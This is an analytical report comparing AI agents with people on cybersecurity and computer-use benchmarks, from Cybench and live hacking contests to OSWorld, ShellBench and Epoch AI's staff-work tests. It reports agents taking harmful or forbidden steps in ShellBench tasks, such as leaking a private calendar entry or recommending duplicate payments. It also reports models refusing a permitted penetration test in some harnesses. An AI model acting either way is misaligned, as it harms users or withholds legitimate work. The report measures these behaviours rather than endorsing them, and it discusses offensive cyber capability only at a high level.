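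An agent gets the same credit for solving a challenge whether it takes ten minutes or ten hours, so solving one with a long first solve time doesn't necessarily mean it worked as fast as the winning team. Some published scores also allow 10 or 30 attempts. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) gives one of the few agent times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 38 minutes on a challenge that Anthropic thought would take a skilled person at least an hour. But that estimate is for one person, and the fastest of many experienced teams might have needed much less time.

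### From 15% to 93%

Stanford HAI gives 15% for 2024 instead of 17.5%, which is probably a mistake. The 15.0% that Zhang and colleagues report for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is its guided score. TakeOverBench, which copies the Cybench leaderboard, lists the model at 18% and has no entry at 15%. The difference between 15% and 17.5% is one challenge, so it hardly affects the trend.

Stanford HAI does not name the system that scored 93%, but the figure matches the average single-attempt success rate of 0.93 that Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 4.6 on 37 of the 40 challenges. Anthropic did not run the other three because of technical problems and lack of time. On the full set, the score would have been about 86% if the model had failed all three and 94% if it had solved them.

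| Model | Release | Leaderboard | Anthropic, 37 challenges | Anthropic, 35 challenges, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 18% | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 20% | | |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 38% | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | 55% | 60% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | | 79% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | | | 100% |

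The last column differs because Anthropic later dropped two more challenges and found that its grading had rejected some successful submissions. Even if Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed those two challenges, removing them would have raised its score by less than five points, so the grading errors probably account for at least half of its ten-point gain. The 93% that the AI Index publicized was therefore too low for the challenges Anthropic ran, though it may have been too high for the full set of 40.

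Other researchers seem to have used a subset too. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 45.9% and 48.6% for GPT-5 in two harnesses, which match 17 and 18 challenges out of 37.

None of these details could explain a rise of more than 75 points, but changes in the test conditions explain part of it. The agents of 2024 had 15 commands and a short memory, while Claude Opus 4.6 had a code editor and could run several terminal sessions at once. Anthropic's own tests give a cleaner comparison. With ten attempts per challenge, Anthropic measured 35.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months later.

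Models may also have learned some of the answers, because the competitions' organizers published their challenges with detailed solutions, all of which are now at least two years old. Zhang and colleagues note that, in another collection of challenges, a version of Claude 3 beat the median human score on a university contest's 2022 finals but scored nothing on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. Nobody has shown that memorization explains the recent Cybench scores, but challenges newer than a model's training data are a safer test of skill.

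### After saturation

Anthropic declared Cybench saturated in February 2026, 18 months after its release, although Zhang and colleagues had hoped it would stay relevant "for years to come". Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once in 30 attempts, every challenge it was given. In April 2026, Anthropic called the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about leading models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also treats it as essentially saturated.

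A saturated benchmark can still confirm that a model has reached a certain level or reveal that a new version has got worse, according to *FrontierCyber* by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. Such a benchmark cannot distinguish the strongest models from one another or show how much risk they pose. Irregular has turned to tests on real systems, and Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a similar move among other evaluators.

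### Agents in live competitions

A live competition gives people and agents the same new challenges on the same clock, which removes most of the problems with first solve times. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, and the training platform Hack The Box ran an "AI vs Human" contest with 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that outside teams designed many of the agents and that Palisade's own entry, built on Claude Code, came second among the AI teams.

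*CAI* (2025) describes another of the agents, which worked with minimal human supervision. The agent captured all the flags except the last and finished in the top 20 overall. It captured its final flag 30 minutes before the next AI team captured its own. This is a strong result against people, although the test covered only two categories.

Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions, with very uneven results. In PicoCTF, a contest aimed at high school students, Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges and came 297th out of 10,460 teams. Anthropic describes this as the top 3%, but 3,927 teams solved nothing. Among the rest, Claude was in the top 5%.

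Claude did much worse against stronger opponents. It solved nothing in PlaidCTF, a contest for experts. In a competition run by Airbnb, it was fourth early on but finished 39th, so its rank depended heavily on when it was measured. An agent can solve the easier challenges quickly and then get stuck while people continue to score.

Claude also came 10th of 28 in an eight-hour contest to defend a network. The organizers attacked it less aggressively than they attacked the human teams, so the result is weak evidence of its defensive skill.

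These contests tested models that are now more than a year old. A successor, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), ran autonomous agents alongside a 24-hour university competition, on the same challenges as the human teams. Most of the challenges were slightly harder than typical university problems, and two or three approached the level of DEF CON, one of the hardest competitions. But the study's human participants also used AI assistants, so their results cannot serve as an unaided human baseline. Such a baseline will probably become harder to obtain as more competitors use AI.

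### Professionals and agents on the same network

Lin and colleagues made the most realistic direct comparison. Ten security professionals, each paid $2,000, agreed to spend at least ten hours looking for weaknesses in a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Agents received the same kind of virtual machine, and the researchers counted only the first ten hours of the longest runs.

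The team built one of the harnesses, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to other agents and a separate component checks their findings. The researchers tested it once with GPT-5 throughout and once with a mixture of models, including Claude Sonnet 4 for the subordinate agents.

No checker could grade this work, because nobody knew in advance what weaknesses the network had. The researchers and the university's staff reviewed each report, and the total score was

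$$S = \sum_i (TC_i + W_i)$$

For each weakness *i*, *TC* reflects how hard it was to find and exploit, and *W* ranges from 1 for a minor weakness to 8 for a critical one. Participants who confirmed a weakness without exploiting it received a lower *TC*.

| Participant | Valid findings | Invalid reports | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 0 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 | 2 | 95.2 |
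| Second-best professional | 8 | 0 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 5 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 3 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 0 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 3 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS with several models outscored nine of the ten professionals. Its developers designed the scoring, which could have favored it, but it would still have ranked second on severity alone and third on either technical complexity or the number of valid findings. The professional who beat it had studied the network before the official start.

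The agents' main weakness was accuracy. About a third of the reports from the two ARTEMIS runs were invalid (7 of 22), compared with 2 of 71 from the professionals. The scoring formula does not penalize invalid reports, although someone has to spend time checking them. Agents also struggled with graphical interfaces. Lin and colleagues give a cost of $18 an hour for "certain" ARTEMIS variants, compared with $60 for a professional, but the variant that came second may not be among them.

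The study ran each configuration only once and tested only ten professionals, whose scores ranged from 25 to 111. It shows that an agent could compete with good professionals in late 2025, but a second run might have placed it several ranks higher or lower.

The study also shows that Cybench scores are a poor guide to performance on this kind of work. On Cybench, GPT-5 did about as well in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent, the simple harness that Zhang and colleagues built. On the real network, GPT-5 beat five professionals when run in ARTEMIS, two in Codex and none in CyAgent. Planning and keeping track of a long job matter far more across that network's 8,000 machines than on a single machine. Claude Code and another harness, MAPTA, found nothing because their models refused the task, although the same models did not refuse in ARTEMIS.

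### Known flaws in real software

CyberGym, one of the main successors to Cybench, has 1,507 tasks based on known flaws in real open-source programs. The agent receives a general description of a flaw and has to trigger it. In October 2025, Anthropic measured a success rate of 28.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with one attempt and a $2 spending limit per task. With 30 attempts and no spending limit, the success rate was 66.7%, at a cost of about $45 per task.

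By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym in a single attempt, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic. That may already be close to the maximum, within about a year of the benchmark's release. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the flaw descriptions are too vague, and suspects that the instructions don't make it clear enough that an agent must trigger only the described flaw. When any crash counts, leading models succeed more than 95% of the time. CyberGym has no human success rate to compare these scores with.

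Newer tests leave agents more room to improve. Irregular's CyScenarioBench requires an agent to complete an operation from start to finish. Epoch AI lists success rates of 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Claude Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026.

CyberBench, from Vals AI, also tests defence. An agent has to reproduce a bug and repair it, and the repair passes only if the program then behaves as it does with the maintainers' own fix. The repair doesn't have to copy theirs. In one example, DeepSeek, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 all passed with compact repairs where the maintainers had made a broader change.

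### Simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether agents can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, where each step depends on earlier ones. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose steadily with each multiplication of the computing budget, and AISI saw no plateau.

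None of those models finished either network. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the difference between the two models.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first leading model to complete an outside tester's simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack would take an expert 10 hours or more, though this figure is an estimate rather than a timed result. AISI's simulated networks are also easier than many real targets because they are small and undefended, and the agent starts with access to them. A success shows that an agent can sustain a long attack when nobody is trying to stop it. AISI is adding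 active defences to its tests.

AISI found that GLM-5.2, an openly available model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on the simulated networks and as Claude Opus 4.6 on shorter tasks. That put it four to seven months behind the leading closed models.

### Cyber time horizons

AISI also estimates time horizons for security work. Like METR, it relates an agent's success to human working time, but it reports the length of task that the agent completes 80% of the time. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Each time is for a single expert's work, which avoids the main faults of first solve times. AISI estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes.

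In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which would almost triple it in a year. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, a rate that would make the horizon nearly six times as long after a year. That estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

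AISI cannot say by how much, because its tasks have become too easy for the best models. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them in every attempt. As on METR's suite, the best models now fail too few long tasks for a precise estimate. The lengths of the six longest tasks are also uncertain, because AISI has few timed human results for them.

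AISI limits each attempt in these tests to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models fairly. Without that limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Working with Irregular, AISI found that recent models can make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than standard tests allow. The published horizons are therefore better evidence of the trend than of the most an agent can do.

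### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Claude Mythos Preview drew particular attention because Anthropic restricted access to it, citing a leap in its hacking ability. In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and distinguished between finding a flaw in software and developing an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw.

AI agents clearly improved at developing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests of this skill, into a single index. On that index, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Because these intervals overlap, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than its lead over the trend. Epoch AI later found that GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the trend, which suggests that the jump was not limited to one company's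 model.

Anthropic saw the same change in a test on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, with some of the browser's protections removed. Claude Mythos Preview exploited four flaws, while Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

The gain in finding flaws is much harder to measure because no public benchmark of it still has room for improvement. Epoch AI instead looked at reports of serious flaws from 21 large organizations. The number of reports was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave selected organizations access to the model. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use, so the organizations may have found more flaws because they searched much harder, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones.

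Several AI tools had already examined the curl project's heavily audited code before Claude Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, by contrast, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers, though the model did not find any new kinds of flaw. These results could both be true if earlier models had already found most of the detectable flaws in curl.

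Epoch AI thinks the practical advantage may be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. A model that can build a working exploit can use it to check that a flaw is real before anyone else has to. That would address the ARTEMIS agents' clearest weakness compared with the professionals in 2025, when about a third of the agents' reports were invalid.

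## Whether a score above the human baseline means human-level computer use

Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, write that computer-use agents have "surpassed human performance on many standard benchmarks". As a statement about scores, this is correct. To conclude from it that agents use computers as well as people do, a reader has to accept five premises:

1. The agent really did outscore the people in the study.
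2. Those people stand for competent computer users.
3. The people and the agent worked under comparable conditions.
4. The tasks stand for computer work in general.
5. Success on a single attempt is what matters to somebody handing over the work.

On OSWorld, the best agents outscored the students by more than chance can explain. But the students were new to the software, so their scores represent capable newcomers rather than daily users.

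### Conditions for people and for agents

The largest difference in conditions was knowledge of the software. Epoch AI suspects that the students spent much of their time on the slower tasks learning programs such as GIMP. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about these programs. Some OSWorld tasks even came from online forums and tutorials, the kind of text that models learn from.

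This favored the agents, though not obviously unfairly, because knowing a program is part of being good at using it. Still, the agents were beating people who lacked that knowledge. Experienced users would probably also have interpreted vague instructions better. The two reviewers at Epoch AI noticed that the more either of them knew about the usual standards for slides, images or code, the less often that person found an instruction hopelessly ambiguous.

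Motivation probably favored the agents too, because they can lose track of a task but don't get bored. An employer using agents would get the same advantage, so there is little reason to correct for it.

Agents can also write code quickly, and some do so even when their harness has no tool for it. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install two Python packages to copy contact details from a set of documents into a spreadsheet. A student could have done the same, but few people would write a program for a two-minute task.

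People had the advantage of watching the screen instead of working from screenshots. Aggarwal and colleagues encountered this difference when they sped up the software between the model and the desktop, cutting the time a screenshot takes to come back after an action from the usual two or three seconds to less than 30 milliseconds. GPT-6 Astra then took longer over its tasks, averaging 99.0 seconds instead of 89.5. In one case, it chose "Save As" and received a screenshot from before the dialog had opened. It didn't request another screenshot until 5.8 seconds later, whereas a person would have seen the dialog appear.

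Xie and colleagues do not report whether the students had a time limit, so the effect of time limits is unknown. Extra attempts would hardly have helped the best agents. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 OSWorld tasks. It fully completed 87.2% of the tasks in an average run and 88.0% at least once.

Most of the known differences therefore favored agents. A motivated user who knew the programs well would probably have scored above 72%, but nobody has measured by how much.

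### Speed and cost beside human labour

In mid-2025, agents were less efficient than people. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) provides a hand-made and cross-checked record of an efficient way to do each of the 369 OSWorld tasks. Even the best of 16 agents took significantly more steps than the records contain. The main cause of delay was the calls to the AI model for planning, reflection and judging progress. *OSWorld-Human* proposed grouping actions so that one call could cover several clicks and keystrokes.

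Leading agents now work this way. GPT-6 Astra performed about 19 actions per OSWorld task in only six groups. When Aggarwal and colleagues allowed one action per response, with the model at its highest effort setting, its score did not change but the average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. (Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it acts.)

They run every agent on the same kind of virtual machine and start timing when the agent receives the instruction. To save money, they use 50 tasks from OSWorld and 52 from OSWorld 2.0, chosen so that agents' scores and ranks stay close to those on larger sets. The agents' scores below include partial credit.

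| Benchmark | Who | Score | Time per task | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Students, 2024 | 72.4% | 112 seconds (median) | |
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 5, low effort | 87.6% | 86 seconds | $0.39 |
| OSWorld | GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 90.8% | 90 seconds | $0.53 |
| OSWorld | Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 91.6% | 127 seconds | $0.11 |
| OSWorld | Kimi K3, maximum effort | 89.6% | 444 seconds | $0.50 |
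| OSWorld 2.0 | Human annotators | None | about 1.6 hours (median) | |
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 75.0% | 15 minutes | $7.39 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium effort | 59.9% | 34 minutes | $2.91 |

On short tasks, the fastest good agents now take about as long as a newcomer, or a little less. The agents' times are averages and the students' is a median, which if anything favors the students. Speed varies far more between agents than success does. Kimi K3 scored almost as high as GPT-6 Astra but took nearly five times as long. Reducing reasoning doesn't always make an agent faster. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds at low effort and 268 seconds at medium effort, because at low effort it kept repeating actions that had not worked.

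On the longer tasks, agents are several times faster than people. OpenAI reports about 40 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, more than twice the time Aggarwal and colleagues measured, but OpenAI simulated delays and used a different set of tasks. Both figures are well below the human time of 1.6 hours.

To compare costs, divide the model cost by the time a person needs. GPT-6 Astra costs $0.53 for a task that takes a newcomer 112 seconds, which is equivalent to a wage of about $17 an hour. For Gemini 3.8 Flash the equivalent is about $3.50. These figures leave out the time somebody spends checking the work. Let *c* be the agent's cost, *w* the worker's wage, *t* the time the worker would need for the task, *v* the time needed to check the agent's result, and *p* the agent's success rate. If the worker redoes every failed task, handing it over saves money only when

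$$c + w\,[v + (1-p)\,t] < w\,t$$

At a hypothetical wage of $30 an hour and GPT-6 Astra's success rate of 87.2%, using the agent is worthwhile only if the check takes less than 34 seconds and catches every failure. A careful user would gain very little on many two-minute chores. On a job of 1.6 hours, the same worker's time costs $48, so the check can take much longer. But there is also far more to check, and agents still leave most of these jobs unfinished in some respect.

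### Small tasks and whole jobs

A typical OSWorld task is a small piece of a larger job. According to Epoch AI, the median task needs six actions, such as clicks or text entries. One six-action task is to fill the background layer of an image with green, with the image already open in GIMP. About 12% of the tasks need more than 20 actions and 5% need more than 50. One task that needs 104 actions is to mark multiple-choice exams and enter the scores in a spreadsheet.

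The tasks are realistic, as Epoch AI says, because people do fill in backgrounds and add page numbers. But before doing so, a person has to decide that the background should be green, then find and open the right file. The benchmark leaves out most of that earlier work, so a high score is poor evidence that an agent could do it.

The choice of software matters less. All of OSWorld's tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, mostly with free programs such as LibreOffice, whereas most office workers use Windows and Microsoft Office. Epoch AI points to evidence that training on one operating system improves performance on another. Developers probably train agents most on popular systems, so OSWorld could understate what agents can do on an ordinary office computer.

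The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* are much closer to whole jobs. They take agents more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 for the original, and most need information from at least two applications or services. But *OSWorld 2.0* has no human score, so the well-known human baseline for desktop use still comes from the original OSWorld, which consists mainly of small tasks.

### Public tasks and new ones

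OSWorld's tasks and reference files are public, so models may have met them in training. Epoch AI rates the risk of contamination as "medium".

The clearest measurement of how models perform on new tasks comes from ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because models might have been exposed to older flaws, OpenAI built a second version using flaws from June to August 2026.

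| Model | ExploitBench | New version, June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |

Both models scored far lower on the new flaws. Memory of the old flaws may explain part of the drop, but the new ones may also be harder to exploit, and the scores don't show how much each factor contributed. A perfect score on public tasks was therefore a poor guide to the level of ability. The improvement between models was still real, since GPT-6 Astra scored seven times as high as its predecessor on the new set.

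For desktop work, the closest thing to such a test is *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which let users choose a Windows or Ubuntu machine, set it up and type in a task they made up on the spot. Two unnamed agents then attempted the task on identical machines. The user watched recordings of both, judged whether each had succeeded, and picked the better one. After filtering, the study had 2,201 votes from 1,058 users on 12 agents.

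The votes produce a rating *E* for each agent, from which the chance that users prefer agent *A* to agent *B* is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_B-E_A)/400}}$$

Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rating, 1167, and CoACT-1 had 1043. The rating formula predicts that users would prefer Claude about two times in three. But on OSWorld-Verified, CoACT-1 was 17 points ahead in the summer of 2025. On the users' own tasks, Claude succeeded 52.0% of the time and CoACT-1 41.8%. CoACT-1 had only 110 votes, so chance could just about explain this 10-point gap, but it could not plausibly explain the loss of a 17-point lead. Wang and colleagues found that agents with extra tools often chose the wrong tool or misused it on unfamiliar tasks.

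They also sorted 1,000 of the tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led in both groups, but UI-TARS-1.5, an agent trained for graphical interfaces, ranked higher on the OSWorld-like tasks than on the others. Training on similar tasks would have this effect even if the developers had never used the benchmark.

The agents in this study are now old and its success rates are outdated, but it still gives a reason for caution about today's scores. If a 17-point lead over another agent can vanish when users choose the tasks, a similar lead over students might shrink too. Nobody knows whether it would, because no people attempted the users' tasks.

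### Repeated success and safety on everyday requests

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested current models in November 2026 on 100 newly written tasks, and they plan to release only 20 of them. They grouped more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants by topic, and developers built a task around each chosen topic. In each task, the agent gets a workspace (median 188 files) that includes outdated records and sometimes phishing emails. The agent uses typed commands and other tools instead of a mouse, so the results reflect how well it handles everyday errands more than how well it uses graphical interfaces.

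In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that every guest can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but according to an email, a private party has booked it for that evening. Another has a table available, but at the wrong branch.

An AI judge grades 90 of the tasks against a list of criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. GPT-6 Astra did best.

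| | Single attempt | At least once in three | All three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| Average of all model and harness pairs | 44.4% | 61.2% | 28.2% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on about a quarter of the tasks, but on only two of the 50 OSWorld tasks. The same model can be almost perfectly consistent on short desktop chores and quite inconsistent on errands with messy files. The single-attempt success rate is therefore enough to judge a one-off request, but not a chore that an agent repeats every week.

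Some of the inconsistency comes from the grading. When Koc and colleagues had the judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. The all-or-nothing rule is also severe, and it fails attempts that many users would have been happy with. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place, but only 152 passed, mostly because the rest did not name every file that supported the choice.

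Safety failures are harder to excuse. More than half of the judge's criteria concern harmful or forbidden steps, such as revealing a private calendar entry in a reply to a clinic. Of the 53,100 attempts, 15.7% failed at least one of these criteria, compared with 9.4% of GPT-6 Astra's attempts. In one task about freight bills, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. About one in ten attempts that met every correctness criterion still failed on safety, and a checker that tested only the requested result would have passed them.

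Some of the safety failures are fairly mild. Among the 20 tasks for release, the criterion that agents failed most often required a plan to keep a child's school pickup covered, and an answer that never mentioned the pickup also failed. The judge also makes mistakes. Human annotators confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures they reviewed, but found three failures among 84 passes. Since passes are so much more common, the two kinds of error roughly cancel, and the overall rate may be about right even though any single verdict is doubtful.

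OpenAI reports that on a related test of its own, which uses desktop tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, the failure measure fell from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Newer models still do not succeed consistently on some kinds of office work. In a test of finding figures in real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI's results in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

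These results show that a score in the high eighties on OSWorld is weak evidence of how often an agent will handle a messier request correctly and safely. They don't show that agents are less dependable than people. People also overlook emails and pay invoices twice, and ShellBench compares models and harnesses without a human group.

### The standard for an employee

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, which is a much harder test than matching a newcomer's performance. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks that range from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. People graded the results against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

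Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, a large gain over its predecessor within a few weeks, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%. The two models score about the same on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, so the index does not reflect the 17-point gap between them on this work.

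Two Claude models reached a contractor's level on one task, analyzing a data center. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness for anyone who hopes agents will check their own work.

Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark results differ from performance on real work. Developers usually design benchmarks to separate new models from old ones, not to compare them with people. They also favor tasks that are easy to grade. And companies sometimes train models specifically to score well on a benchmark.

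The tasks come from one research organisation, and an agent that fails its standard could still be very useful to it. The comparison is also with that standard rather than with people's measured performance, and some employees presumably miss it on some days. Even so, Epoch AI's result is consistent with the OSWorld scores, because an agent can beat a newcomer at changing the background of an image and still fall short of a designer who has to decide what the image should show.

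### The case for the inference

The case for the inference is stronger than these objections may suggest. Scores dropped on the harder OSWorld 2.0 and later versions of Terminal-Bench, then began to climb again within months. If agents had merely learned to pass OSWorld, their progress should have stopped when developers introduced these tests. Aggarwal and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Astra on two other recent benchmarks. It scored between 88% and 94% on MyPCBench, which consists of errands on one fictional person's computer, and between 87% and 94% on the long tasks of CUA-World. Those scores include partial credit and AI models did the grading, but an agent that knew only OSWorld's answers could not have earned them.

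The agents' lead over the students is also wide, at 12 points or more. If agents and students were equally able, faulty tasks, unfair conditions and chance would all have to favor the agents strongly to produce such a lead. GPT-6 Astra also received full credit on 42 of the 50 OSWorld tasks in all five runs, which answers the old objection that agents are inconsistent, at least for short tasks.

Newcomers are sometimes the right people to compare with. Someone who edits a photograph once a year is choosing between using the agent and spending an evening working it out in GIMP, so whether the agent can match a professional doesn't matter to them. Much everyday computer use is like this, because people often come across programs, forms and settings that they have never seen before and will not see again.

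These arguments make it hard to dismiss the gains as an artefact of one benchmark. They do not justify extending the comparison from newcomers to experienced staff, or from small tasks to whole jobs, because the human results needed for that are either missing or show people outperforming the agents.

### What can be said for each kind of task

For short desktop tasks with a stated goal, the evidence mostly supports the claim that agents have reached human-level computer use. The best agents succeed more often than capable people who are new to the software, take about the same time, and usually get the same result when they repeat the task. It is not known whether they beat experienced users.

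On long desktop tasks, agents are much faster than people and can do a large part of the work for a few dollars. In the best published results, however, they still fully complete fewer than half of OSWorld 2.0 tasks. Agents are therefore useful for producing a draft quickly, provided someone competent checks it.

On terminal tasks, only claims about progress between agents are safe, because there is no human score to compare them with.

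Security work has the best direct comparisons between agents and people, including the trial against ten professionals on a real network, though the agents in them date from 2025. Current models score much higher on the benchmarks and would probably do better, but showing that they match professionals in general would require a new trial against people on fresh targets.

The scores do not support a claim of human-level work on everyday errands or professional assignments. ShellBench has no human result, and in Epoch AI's test every model fell short of the standard for an employee.
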